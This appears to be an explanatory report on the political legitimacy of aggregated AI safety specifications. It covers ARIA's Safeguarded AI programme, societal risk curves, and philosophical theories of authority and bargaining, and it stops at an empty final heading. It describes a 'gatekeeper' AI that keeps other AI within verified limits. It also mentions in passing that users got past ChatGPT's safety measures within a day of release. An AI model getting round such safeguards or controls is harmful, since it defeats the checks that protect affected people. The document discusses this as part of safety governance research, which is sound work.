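# When aggregated AI safety specifications have political authority

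## What an aggregated safety specification is and why its legitimacy is in question

An aggregated safety specification is a formal statement of how much risk an AI system may impose on people. A fixed procedure, such as a vote or a bargaining formula, produces it by combining the preferences of many stakeholders. Engineers in nuclear energy and aviation already work to numerical risk limits. Since 2024, a group of AI researchers has argued that AI systems should come with a mathematical proof that they stay within such a limit, and that the public should have a say in setting it. Because people disagree about acceptable risk, some will have to live with a specification they opposed, which raises the question of whether it has legitimate political authority over them.

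### The guaranteed-safe design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the proposal its technical form. It argues that testers can find unsafe behavior, but have little reason to conclude that none remains when they find none. Evaluators tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. The paper therefore proposes that the developer of a sufficiently dangerous system should have to show, with numbers, that the system is safe.

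Such a showing needs three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. For a controller that balances an electricity grid, it would cover demand, generators, lines and the people who operate them. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, often as a cap on the probability of some defined harm. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification relative to the world model and, where possible, produces a proof certificate that outsiders can check.

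In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that turns the system's past observations and actions into its next action, and m is a world model. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy causes no deaths in a year. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result falls in "some permissible set", such as all values above 0.99999. The choice of what ψ measures and the choice of which values are permissible are both inputs to the mathematics.

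The first criterion in Dalrymple and his co-authors' definition of guaranteed safe AI is that the safety specification "encodes societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Because deliberation is only an ideal here, a system whose specification one company wrote alone could still count as guaranteed safe, so long as the verifier gives a quantitative guarantee and the world model covers all the relevant future effects. Deliberation also differs from aggregation, since people who deliberate exchange reasons and may change their minds, whereas an aggregation rule computes a result from their preferences as they stand. The definition doesn't specify how deliberation would lead to aggregation.

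The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 90%. The limitation comes from gaps in our knowledge, which better science can reduce.

Better science does not help with the specification in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm in which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The default is an input to the definition and varies with context. Suppose the grid controller cuts off a village during a shortage. The villagers have suffered harm if the default is an uninterrupted supply, but not if it is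 the supply they would have had under the old human operators, who would also have cut them off. Even the most accurate model of the grid does not show which default is right.

The authors see a political benefit in this formality. In other safety-critical industries, developers must state the assumptions behind a safety claim, and regulators or the public can then challenge those assumptions. A written specification would allow the same for AI, an improvement on systems whose developers keep their training goals private. It would help most citizens less than regulators, since few people can read a formula in probabilistic logic. Being able to inspect a limit also doesn't give anyone the power to change it.

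### A specification in numbers

A societal risk curve sets a limit on how often accidents of each size may happen. Engineers also call it an F-N curve, because it plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) expressed interest in adapting these curves to high-stakes AI.

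A hypothetical curve might allow accidents killing 10 or more people once in 1,000 years, and accidents killing 100 or more once in 100,000 years. Accidents with ten times the deaths must then be 100 times rarer, so the curve follows F = 0.1/N². A gentler curve from the same starting point, F = 0.01/N, would require them to be only ten times rarer.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit on the steep curve (0.1/N²) | Limit on the gentler curve (0.01/N) |
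|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 10 million years | once in 100,000 years |

The difference between the curves determines which machines may run. For example, a controller might have two possible designs. Design A causes an accident that kills 10 people once every 1,200 years, an average of one death every 120 years. Design B causes an accident that kills 100 people once every 50,000 years, an average of one death every 500 years. The gentler curve allows both designs. The steep curve allows only A, even though B would kill about a quarter as many people in the long run.

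One argument for the steep curve is that an accident that kills a hundred people at once can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community, while ten separate accidents spread over centuries will not. An argument against it is that each person who dies under design A loses as much as each person who would die under B. Reasonable people disagree about how steep the curve should be, and no proof can settle the question because it is a value choice. A verifier can prove that A meets the steep curve and B fails it, but it can prove just as rigorously that both meet the gentler one.

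The same few numbers also reflect other choices. The curve covers deaths but not injuries, lost livelihoods or who dies. The specification must also state what the limit applies to. If it applies to each AI system separately, and a country runs 1,000 systems that only just meet it, accidents killing ten or more people would happen about once a year.

People would set these numbers differently, so their answers have to be aggregated. Suppose that, for accidents killing 100 or more, residents near a plant will accept one in a million years, a regulator one in 100,000 years and the operator one in 10,000 years. Using the middle value would set the limit at the regulator's figure, while using the strictest would set it at the residents'. The choice of rule is itself open to dispute, and under any rule somebody will be subject to a limit they argued against.

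### ARIA's attempt to build both halves

ARIA, a public research funder, combined the technical and political sides of the idea in one £59 million program, Safeguarded AI. In the program's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described its goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed specifications. One of his example specifications was an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

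He also warned that his method for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications would work equally well for bad ones, and that "those specifications may not be adequately informed by all affected stakeholders". The plan addressed this through a strand of work that ARIA called sociotechnical integration. Its purpose was to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, to suggest bargaining solutions, and to help make go/no-go decisions about each new deployment or release.

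ARIA opened the call for this strand in October 2024, offering £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, and listed several open problems. It wanted tools for a representative group to deliberate about safety specifications and risk thresholds. It also wanted voting mechanisms or quantitative bargaining solutions for "irreconcilable differences" in people's goals and risk tolerances, which implies that deliberation will not always produce agreement. Under the heading of governability, it asked how to elicit societal risk curves from the public and how to secure representation, accountability and explanation. Two further problems concerned the internal governance of organizations that develop such systems and the fair distribution of the economic gains.

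ARIA said it would judge the projects by their ability to shape the design and deployment of the systems. That is a sensible test for a research funder, but a project could pass it and still produce a procedure that the affected public has no reason to accept.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page lists six teams that won funding. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads the team closest to this report's subject. It works on aggregating safety preferences through social choice, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberative specifications, and Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute work on better formal models of society. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI studies AI that follows the law. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations works on governance models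 for organizations that do advanced AI research. The sixth team, Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham with Yang Zhang at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, is looking for ways to verify an AI system's safety while preserving privacy.

The program then changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected, so many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning work and decided to broaden the mathematical toolkit instead. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of critical infrastructure.

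The second program thesis followed in May 2026, under a new program director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reported that the £18 million once meant for machine learning had gone to tooling. She also gave a political reason for the change. Timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and the program would now concentrate on making society more resilient. This probably postpones the question of legitimacy, since hardly anyone objects to the specification of a firewall that keeps intruders out of a water system. People are more likely to object to a cap on deaths from an automated grid, and energy and transport remain on the program's list of later applications.

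The sociotechnical strand survived the change, and its central problem remains unsolved. Ammann still asks how choices about acceptable risk can be "legitimate with respect to the stakeholders they affect", and still wants bargaining solutions, now including ones that work with partial information about people's preferences. Her standard of success is that specifications reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This endorsement is hypothetical, so winning a vote is neither necessary nor sufficient for a specification to meet the standard.

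The status of the planned second phase is less clear. In 2024 ARIA set aside another £1 million to evaluate the finished systems' effects on society, and expected to open that call around late 2026. Ammann describes the tooling area, which includes the strand, as fully funded and expects the program to conclude at the end of 2027. He does not mention a second phase. By June 2026 the updated program page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, listed the 2024 sociotechnical call among its archived calls.

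### Legitimacy, authority and compliance

"Legitimate" has several meanings, and a specification may satisfy one but fail another. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) distinguishes two senses. In the prescriptive, or normative, sense, legitimacy is the moral permissibility of holding and using power over others. In the descriptive sense, it depends on what people believe and is more clearly called perceived legitimacy. Surveys and experiments can measure this belief but cannot show that it is correct, since a government may win it through propaganda and a fair procedure may fail to win it.

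Authority goes further than legitimacy because it is the standing to give others a duty to comply. If a city is permitted to let a verified AI system run its traffic lights, its use of the system is legitimate. Even then, a driver at an empty junction at night may have no duty to wait for the green light, and whether the driver has that duty is a question about authority. Engel treats the two together, as many writers do, and makes the duty to obey depend on the legitimate exercise of power. Philosophers have based that duty on consent, fairness and the service that a government provides, among other grounds.

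Compliance, finally, is only behavior, and it is weak evidence of legitimacy because people may follow rules out of habit or fear, or because they see no alternative. Engel reports research on why people obey laws that nobody is likely to enforce against them, in which the strongest influence was how officials and courts had treated them or people close to them. Compliance with a specification is even weaker evidence when the system is a verified AI, because the machine complies, not the people affected. Residents near an automated chemical plant cannot disobey a cap on the frequency of accidents, and they bear whatever risk the cap allows. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects those it cannot show to be safe. A biologist whose harmless order is rejected has no way to break the rule either.

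Political scientists, especially Fritz Scharpf, distinguish input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Engel explains that a government has input legitimacy when its power comes from the electorate and the electorate can take it back, and output legitimacy when it solves problems that people want solved. Defenders of the European Union developed the idea of output legitimacy in response to the complaint that its institutions were too remote from voters. Engel treats both concepts as descriptive, but the same division applies to the normative question. Procedural legitimacy comes from how a decision was made, and outcome-based legitimacy from the quality of what was decided. An aggregated specification could be defended as legitimate either because everyone's preferences counted or because the resulting limit is a good one. Only one of these may be true, since a fair vote can produce a reckless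 limit and a panel of experts can impose a wise one.

People's attitudes do not cleanly separate the two. In a laboratory experiment that Engel ran with Mittone and other colleagues, participants earned money by tedious work and owed 30% of it as a tax, which went to charitable causes from a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a regime in which they had some influence. The more influence a regime gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most participants also expected, correctly, to find the others' choices of recipient acceptable, and the experimenters concluded that people had wanted influence chiefly to get the outcome they preferred, rather than because they valued input legitimacy in itself. A donation game played mostly by students is very different from a decision about fatal accidents, but it suggests some caution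 when a public consultation proves popular, because the participants may have liked it only because they expected to get the outcome they wanted.

Proving that a system obeys a specification establishes none of these kinds of legitimacy, because the proof gives nobody a reason to accept the specification. AI researchers already treat specifying a system and verifying it as separate tasks. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts defining a system's purpose under one heading and assessing whether it works as specified under another.

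The proof still has some political value. People who have agreed on a limit need to know that the operator will keep to it, and they could verify this without trusting the operator if every party could check the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. But this helps only people who already have reason to accept the limit, because for those who reject it, the proof confirms that the machine will do what they object to.

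No aggregated specification of this kind is known to bind the public yet. Dalrymple and his co-authors wrote a position paper, and ARIA's documents from 2024 to 2026 describe theory, tools and planned demonstrations. Much of the evidence about legitimacy must therefore come by analogy from older attempts to quantify public risk, and from the related law, experiments and public consultations. These analogies are imperfect in at least one respect, since an official who applies a numerical limit can usually make an exception, while a verified machine makes only the exceptions written into its specification beforehand.

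## Philosophical arguments about procedure and outcome

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rule binds people because it is good or because the right people made it. Two cases help compare their answers. Suppose that failures of a region's electricity grid kill 12 people a year under human operators, and that an automated controller will replace the operators. In the first case, a panel of engineers and doctors writes a safety specification (the expert specification) that would cut the deaths to four a year. Other experts agree with the estimate, but almost none of the region's two million residents had a say. In the second case, the residents vote, every vote counts equally, and a fair aggregation rule produces a specification (the voted specification) under which seven people a year would die. Assume for now that both cost the same to run, so the voted specification is simply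 worse.

### Five accounts of authority

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that authority exists to serve the people under it. He set out this "service conception" in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and defended a revised version in "The Problem of Authority" (2006). Under his central test, the normal justification thesis, a directive binds a person if she is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by treating it as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself. Once the directive binds, it replaces her own weighing of the reasons. Raz also required that acting rightly on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse would fail this condition, even if an expert would choose better.

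The expert specification easily passes Raz's test. The residents already have reason to avoid being killed and to avoid killing their neighbors, and hardly any of them could estimate how often a grid will fail. Nor can one household decide alone how much risk a shared grid should run. So the specification has authority without a vote, chiefly over the operators, who must install it and not alter it. It may lack authority over a resident who understands the grid better than the panel does, since Raz applies the test person by person.

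The voted specification may also pass Raz's test. The test compares a directive with a person's own judgment, not with the best possible directive, so an operator whose own choices would lead to more than seven deaths a year should follow the vote. But she may know of the experts' stricter limit, and taking good advice is one way of using her own judgment. If she could safely apply the stricter limit instead, she has no reason under Raz's test to defer to the voters.

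Critics replied that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considered whether consent or membership of a community might supply one. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* (2003) that the normal justification thesis does not correctly identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel adds in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) that the service conception cannot explain why a democratic decision would give people a moral reason to comply apart from its good results. In the grid example, the two million votes would matter under the service conception only if they improved the limit or made it easier to follow.

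Richard Arneson sees no defect in that. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he argues that democracy is legitimate because, over time, it produces better consequences than any feasible alternative. A vote is a share of power over other people, and in his view nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them does good overall. This favors the expert specification. Unlike Raz's test, it also counts against the voted one, because four deaths a year was a feasible alternative to seven. But Arneson compares whole systems of government. An unaccountable panel may set a good limit this year and a limit that suits the grid company ten years later, whereas voters can dismiss a government that lets the grid fail. If overruling votes would damage a system that does better in the long run, Arneson has grounds to keep the voted specification despite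 its three extra deaths a year, though the strength of those grounds depends on how reliable the long-run forecast is.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that a just society must treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves. People judge one another's interests poorly and tend to favor their own, usually without noticing. A resident who had no vote therefore has reason to suspect that the panel gave her interests less weight, and she has no public evidence to the contrary. On this account, the expert specification lacks authority over her even if the panel was scrupulous. The voted specification has authority, and an operator who replaced it with the experts' limit would be putting their own judgment above everyone else's.

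Christiano argues that an assembly has no authority to take away some members' votes or basic liberties, and that its authority weakens over a minority that always loses. Three extra deaths a year would not exceed these limits if the risk fell on the whole region, but they might if the deaths always occurred in one village that the majority always outvoted.

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives weight to both procedure and outcome. His "epistemic proceduralism" holds that a decision binds because it came from a procedure that every reasonable point of view could accept and that tends to do better than chance at finding the right answer. Fairness alone is not enough, since a coin toss is also fair. Expertise does not suffice either, because knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. Even a well-qualified panel may share biases that nobody has identified, so a reasonable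 resident can object to its rule, and the expert specification therefore does not bind. The voted specification binds despite being wrong, much as an honest jury's verdict binds a jailer who thinks the prisoner innocent. It would stop binding if the region's votes on risk were no more accurate than chance.

John Rawls reached a similar result in *Political Liberalism*, where he held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable citizen would reject. Citizens must be able to justify those essentials by public reasons, which draw on common sense, uncontroversial science and shared political values rather than one religion or moral theory. The panel's estimates of deaths could count as public reasons, but the panel also needs a constitutional source of power. If a statute passed under an acceptable constitution told the panel to set the limit, the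 expert specification is legitimate. If the grid company convened the panel, accurate estimates do not make the specification legitimate. The voted specification is legitimate if the vote was constitutional, because Rawls allowed that a legitimate law may be mistaken or even somewhat unjust.

These verdicts depend on the two specifications differing only in the number of deaths. Suppose instead that the stricter one requires 30 more hours of planned power cuts per household each year, in a region with 800,000 households. That makes 24 million household-hours without power to save three lives, or eight million for each life. Grid experts can calculate this figure, but they have no special knowledge of whether saving a life is worth that much lost power. Arneson now needs a view about how much electricity matters compared with life before he can rank the outcomes, and Raz needs to know how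 strong each of the residents' reasons is before he can say which limit better serves them. The case for deferring to experts is therefore much stronger for estimating deaths than for choosing the limit.

### Who decides, how and for what

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) evaluates power by what it is used for, how it is used, and who is entitled to hold it. Good ends and careful procedures are not enough to entitle someone to hold power. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He thinks its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures are impeccable, but he denies that it has authority to govern because its power comes from the company's unilateral decision to create it.

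In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) use the same three questions to criticize writing about automated decisions. They argue that many authors call a system illegitimate because it is inaccurate, unfair or inefficient, or because its users lack expertise. These complaints are mainly about how someone uses a power, and a developer who fixed every problem could still have no entitlement to that power. Other authors treat public acceptance as legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron before their misconduct came out. The public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems because they are often secret and look objective, and because people stop questioning systems they depend on every day.

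One argument uses the example of a friend who spends recklessly. You might manage her money far better than she does, but that does not entitle you to take it over. The example is persuasive about personal money, because each person can decide separately. It is weaker against Arneson, because a region has one grid and somebody must decide for everyone. Supporters of the panel would still need to give a reason why it, rather than another body, should decide.

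Consent is one possible source of political authority, but it must be informed and voluntary. People can seldom give such consent to a system they do not understand and cannot avoid. Residents of the region could avoid the grid only by moving away or generating their own power, which the poorest can least afford. Consent therefore works best for low-stakes systems that people can easily do without.

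Public reason also falls short. Rawls meant it for constitutional essentials, and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can settle detailed questions such as what level of risk is acceptable. Their example is software that predicts reoffending. Its designers must balance the harm of detaining people who would not reoffend against the harm of releasing people who would, and reasonable people weigh these harms differently even when they agree on the facts. Public reason may do better where a system has become part of society's basic structure, or where the people subject to it share many beliefs. An electricity grid might qualify as basic structure, but people who agree that everyone needs safe power can still disagree about how many deaths are acceptable.

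Some philosophers are more hopeful about democratic authorization. They argue that people can object to others making decisions for them only when the terms are unequal, and that a process with equal influence removes the inequality. Representatives can decide without a referendum on every system, provided that voters choose them and their policies and can contest what they do. Real democracies fall short of equal influence because money and education are unequally distributed, which makes their decisions less legitimate but not worthless.

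Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI calls for more public participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that AI mostly operates inside institutions that already coerce people, so it creates no new demand for legitimacy. He adds that wider participation would duplicate the work of legislatures and regulators, and take time and money that some people can spare more easily than others. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that power needs a new justification whenever the power or its holder changes, even if the amount of coercion stays the same. When courts adopted COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, its developer Northpointe gained an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt's answer seems right for a specification that a developer writes. Himmelreich's argument is stronger when a lawful regulator gives a machine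 the same limit it already applied to human operators.

The two sides differ less over remedies. Stone and Mittelstadt agree with him that existing legislatures and regulators should do the work, and would leave technical decisions to experts within general guidelines. They compare this with insurance, where the state licenses companies and forbids discrimination but does not set each premium. The comparison does not settle whether a cap on deaths in a safety specification is a general guideline or a technical detail. In discussing public reason, Stone and Mittelstadt list acceptable risk among the matters on which reasonable people disagree, so the cap seems to belong with the guidelines. A legislature that asked only for a "safe" grid would not have authorized any particular cap.

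### Authority over people who receive no orders

Most of these accounts concern laws and commands that people can disobey. Lazar argues that this focus is too narrow, and imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there can steal or assault anyone, so there is no law to obey and nobody to punish. Residents can still ask what gave the designers the right to choose which acts to remove. Lazar concludes that authority is the right to govern, which means settling, implementing and if necessary enforcing the norms of a community. People have a matching duty not to resist or interfere with the governing power, although they may still resist a particular decision.

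Lazar wrote about platforms and language models that stand between people, but his argument also applies to the grid. The specification gives residents no orders, yet it may determine who loses power in a shortage. If the expert panel had authority in his sense, residents would have a duty not to sabotage the controller. In his view, such authority must come from the community through democratic procedures, so the panel lacks it. Democratic authorization also gives community members weaker grounds to complain about honest mistakes, provided that those who govern act on their behalf and follow proper procedures. This supports the voted specification, at least against complaints from residents who could vote.

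Lazar also sets conditions on how the powerful govern. People should be able to influence the rules, see how officials apply them, hold those officials to account, and resist when these protections fail. Ordinary law meets some of these conditions largely as a side effect of how it works. A government must publish its laws if it wants people to follow them voluntarily, and people can disobey in public to protest. An automated controller can work without public rules or people's cooperation. An open vote on its specification therefore meets only some of Lazar's conditions, and a developer would have to build in the remaining protections deliberately.

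### The justificatory gap

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, start from moral uncertainty. If we knew the right limit for the grid, we could justify imposing it by showing the proof to anyone who objected. But reasonable people disagree about such questions, and it is uncertain whether each has a single right answer. This leaves what they call a justificatory gap, which democratic approaches try to fill with a political justification, in which the limit binds because everyone affected helped to set it. The alternative they consider is rule by experts on values, which is more ambitious than deferring to engineers about failure rates.

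One defense of voting is that crowds choose better. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the electorate grows. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority vote among 1,001 people is right about 74% of the time, and among 10,001 people about 98%. But if each is right only 49% of the time, these figures fall to about 26% and 2%. Voters also don't judge independently when they have watched the same news about the same blackout. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem applies to experts too. Fifteen independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority in more than 99% of cases. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, so doubt about whether one exists weakens this defense.

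The other defense is that democracy prevents illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum think the problem with AI is usually coercion rather than authority, because a car that prevents its driver from exceeding a speed limit doesn't command the driver to do anything. They use "authority" more narrowly than Lazar, so the disagreement is partly about words. Coercion depends on having no alternative. A shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces nobody who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. If users can choose among many differently designed systems, then on this view, unlike Lazar's, experts may write the rules for each without coercing anyone.

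That solution is promising for assistants but of little use for the grid, because the region can have only one limit at a time. The coercion argument also doesn't fully cover the grid, since it concerns users whose choices an AI restricts. If a resident dies because the cap was too loose, she was harmed by a risk somebody imposed on her, not by a restriction on her choices, and imposing that risk needs its own justification.

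Experts might also try to fill the gap by accounting for moral uncertainty. Under a rule called "maximize expected choiceworthiness", they score each option under each moral view, weight the scores by how likely each view is to be correct, and choose the option with the highest total. Of the two controllers from the previous section, A has small but more frequent accidents, while B has a rare catastrophe but fewer deaths overall. Suppose a view that counts every death equally has a 60% chance of being correct, and under it A scores four and B ten. A view that treats catastrophes as especially bad has a 40% chance, and under it A scores four and B minus ten. The weighted totals are 4 for A and 2 for B, so the rule selects A even though B scores higher under the more likely view. This is a reasonable way for an uncertain person to decide, but somebody must still choose the weights and scores,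 and anyone who disputes them can ask why that person's figures should govern everyone.

Democratic procedures face a similar regress. Their rules rest on assumptions, such as that votes should count equally, which some of those affected may reject. A vote cannot justify the rules under which it is held, which Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. Christiano could answer that equality is the one assumption nobody can reject without claiming superiority over the others. That defends equal votes better than it defends any particular aggregation rule, since several rules treat voters equally. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on principles too general to regulate a machine, and whoever fills in the details then imposes values on the rest. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democracy may each be insufficient alone. They favor combining the two, with safeguards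 against AI monopolies, but leave open how to do so.

### Whether combined accounts do better

In the workshop position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They propose a floor that preferences may not lower, under which an AI should be competent within constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values may shape the AI's behavior only above that floor. They count a disagreement over values as above the floor if no external benchmark makes one side plainly correct and following either side would respect the constraints.

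Kazeev and Phan's stated target is the aggregation of preferences, but this criterion leaves much of a safety specification open to aggregation. Experience will show whether the estimate of four deaths was accurate, so residents should not vote on it. No benchmark shows how many hours without power a life is worth, so the cap is one of the value tradeoffs on which Kazeev and Phan accept pluralism. The floor therefore protects the voted specification against false data but not against a poor choice about how much risk to accept.

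The floor also raises the question of who decides. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it, but they observe that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern it in practice and see no need for a new institution. Lazar's objection to the Oversight Board would apply to these bodies unless someone with democratic authority had empowered them. Christiano's limits on majority rule are less open to this objection, because they rest on the same public equality that justifies the vote. They are also narrower, and do not exclude a limit merely because it would lead to three more deaths.

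Estlund's combination faces a different difficulty, because testing whether voting beats chance requires a standard for correct answers. His standard relies on disasters that every reasonable person wants to avoid, such as famine and war. A region could similarly check whether its votes had prevented major blackouts, which would expose a reckless procedure. But it could not check whether the voters were right to accept seven deaths a year instead of 30 more hours of power cuts per household, because that depends on the values in dispute.

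It is more practical for elected bodies to set the aim and experts to find the means, as Christiano proposed in his earlier work and as Stone and Mittelstadt suggest for automated systems. This division answers the objections that voters cannot do engineering and that engineers have no mandate to choose values. But choosing the means also involves choosing values. For example, an engineer could easily set the default level of well-being in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of harm without noticing that the choice was political. An elected body would therefore have to approve the finished specification, with a plain account of who bears which risks, and be able to reopen it. Its members would still depend on experts to tell them what the specification does, so the division works only if they can get a second opinion from experts who did not write it.

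Lazar allows that unaccountable power is sometimes the only way to prevent a grave harm, although he thinks such emergencies should be rare. The old grid could be such a case if it were likely to fail before the residents could vote. Stone and Mittelstadt similarly argue that South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate but had an overriding reason to enforce the law against murder. On this reasoning, the operator could run the expert specification at once, because it would save eight lives a year compared with the old grid. The residents would still have grounds to object to who had decided, and once they were able to vote, the emergency would no longer justify deciding without them.

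## Philosophical arguments about bargaining and democratic authorization

A bargain seems to avoid the dispute between experts and voters. If every party gains from a rule, each has their own reason to follow it, and nobody has to show that the rule is wise or that a majority wanted it. This contractarian view matters here because ARIA asked researchers for bargaining solutions, formulas that pick one of the available agreements. The main alternative is democratic authorization, in which the people subject to a rule have an equal say in granting the power to make it and can withdraw that power.

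### A rule that leaves everyone better off

Contractarianism goes back to Thomas Hobbes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, its proponents assume that people are mostly self-interested and can produce more together than alone. But each person does best by cheating while the others cooperate, so everyone expects to be cheated and nobody gets the gains from cooperating. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that morality consists of the constraints rational people would accept to solve this problem.

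The argument applies to the electricity grid from the previous section. If the company and the residents cannot agree on a safety specification, the old grid stays and 12 people a year die. This outcome is the disagreement point. An automated controller could save lives and cut the company's costs, so there are some limits on deaths that both sides would prefer to keeping the old grid. But the residents want a stricter limit than the company does, so the two sides need a principle for choosing one.

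Gauthier's principle was "minimax relative concession", which starts from the largest gain each party could hope for, measured from the disagreement point. A party's relative concession is the share of that gain it gives up, and the principle picks the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose the two sides can choose among four limits, the residents value every life saved equally, and the company values every pound equally.

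| Limit on deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Company's yearly saving | Residents' concession | Company's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | £0 | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | £28 million | 25% | 30% |
| 9 | 3 | £36 million | 62.5% | 10% |
| 12 | 0 | £40 million | 100% | 0% |

With a limit of six, the company makes the larger concession, 30%. Every other limit makes one side concede more than 60%, so the principle selects six. This result doesn't require putting a price on a life, because each concession is measured as a share of that party's own possible gain.

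The last step is compliance. Gauthier argued that rational people would train themselves to keep agreements with others who do the same, because this gives them access to gains that cheats never get. Jean Hampton objected to Hobbes that if self-interest made people cheat before the agreement, it will make them cheat afterwards, and this objection also applies to Gauthier. A proof that the residents can check partly solves this problem.

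Moore points out in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality* that if moral rules further our interests, it is easy to explain why we would follow them. That explains compliance better than it explains authority, because the residents may have a good reason to respect the limit even if the company has no standing to demand it.

Gauthier later gave up the bargaining model. In 2013 he proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the smallest share of possible gain that any party receives. In the grid example this again selects six, which gives the residents 75% of their possible gain and the company 70%. But he now defended the choice with a new account of rational cooperation and no longer claimed that self-interested bargainers would arrive at it. An engineer who builds such a formula into a safety specification therefore can't assume that a theory of bargaining justifies it.

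### Unanimity and its price

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which voting rule self-interested people would want. They are concerned with external costs, the losses that other people's decisions impose on someone without compensation. A familiar private example is a factory that blackens nearby houses. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that a majority also imposes external costs on a minority whenever it outvotes them. Only unanimity prevents these losses, because anyone who would lose can refuse.

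A decision can be unanimous without directly benefiting everyone, because those who gain can compensate the others. If clean air is worth more to a factory's neighbors than a smoke filter costs, the neighbors could pay the owners to install one and still be better off.

Buchanan and Tullock did not recommend unanimity for every decision, because unanimous agreement is hard to reach. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they explain that each person hides how little they would accept, hoping for a larger share of the gain. Under unanimity, each person's consent is worth the whole group's gain because nothing can happen without it, and bargaining gets harder as the group grows. Some towns let owners of 20% of the affected properties block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting 80% of owners to agree is much easier than getting all of them, since no single owner is indispensable.

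People would therefore want the rule with the lowest total of external costs and decision costs. According to Econlib, an online economics library, this means something close to unanimity for decisions that threaten their property rights, and smaller majorities for services such as education and policing. A cap on deaths threatens more than property, so the same reasoning puts it near the unanimity end, but it is hard to say how near. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) shows that a single best majority between the extremes exists only if the curve of total costs has the right shape. Otherwise, unanimity or private choice may have the lowest total, or several majorities may be equally good.

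Unanimity rules also differ in whose agreement they require. *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (Liberty Matters, 2015) distinguishes a rule that lets any willing group go ahead from one that requires the whole political community to authorize the action, and attributes the second to Buchanan and Tullock. A shared grid needs the whole community's agreement, the case in which decision costs are highest.

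### Objections to the bargain

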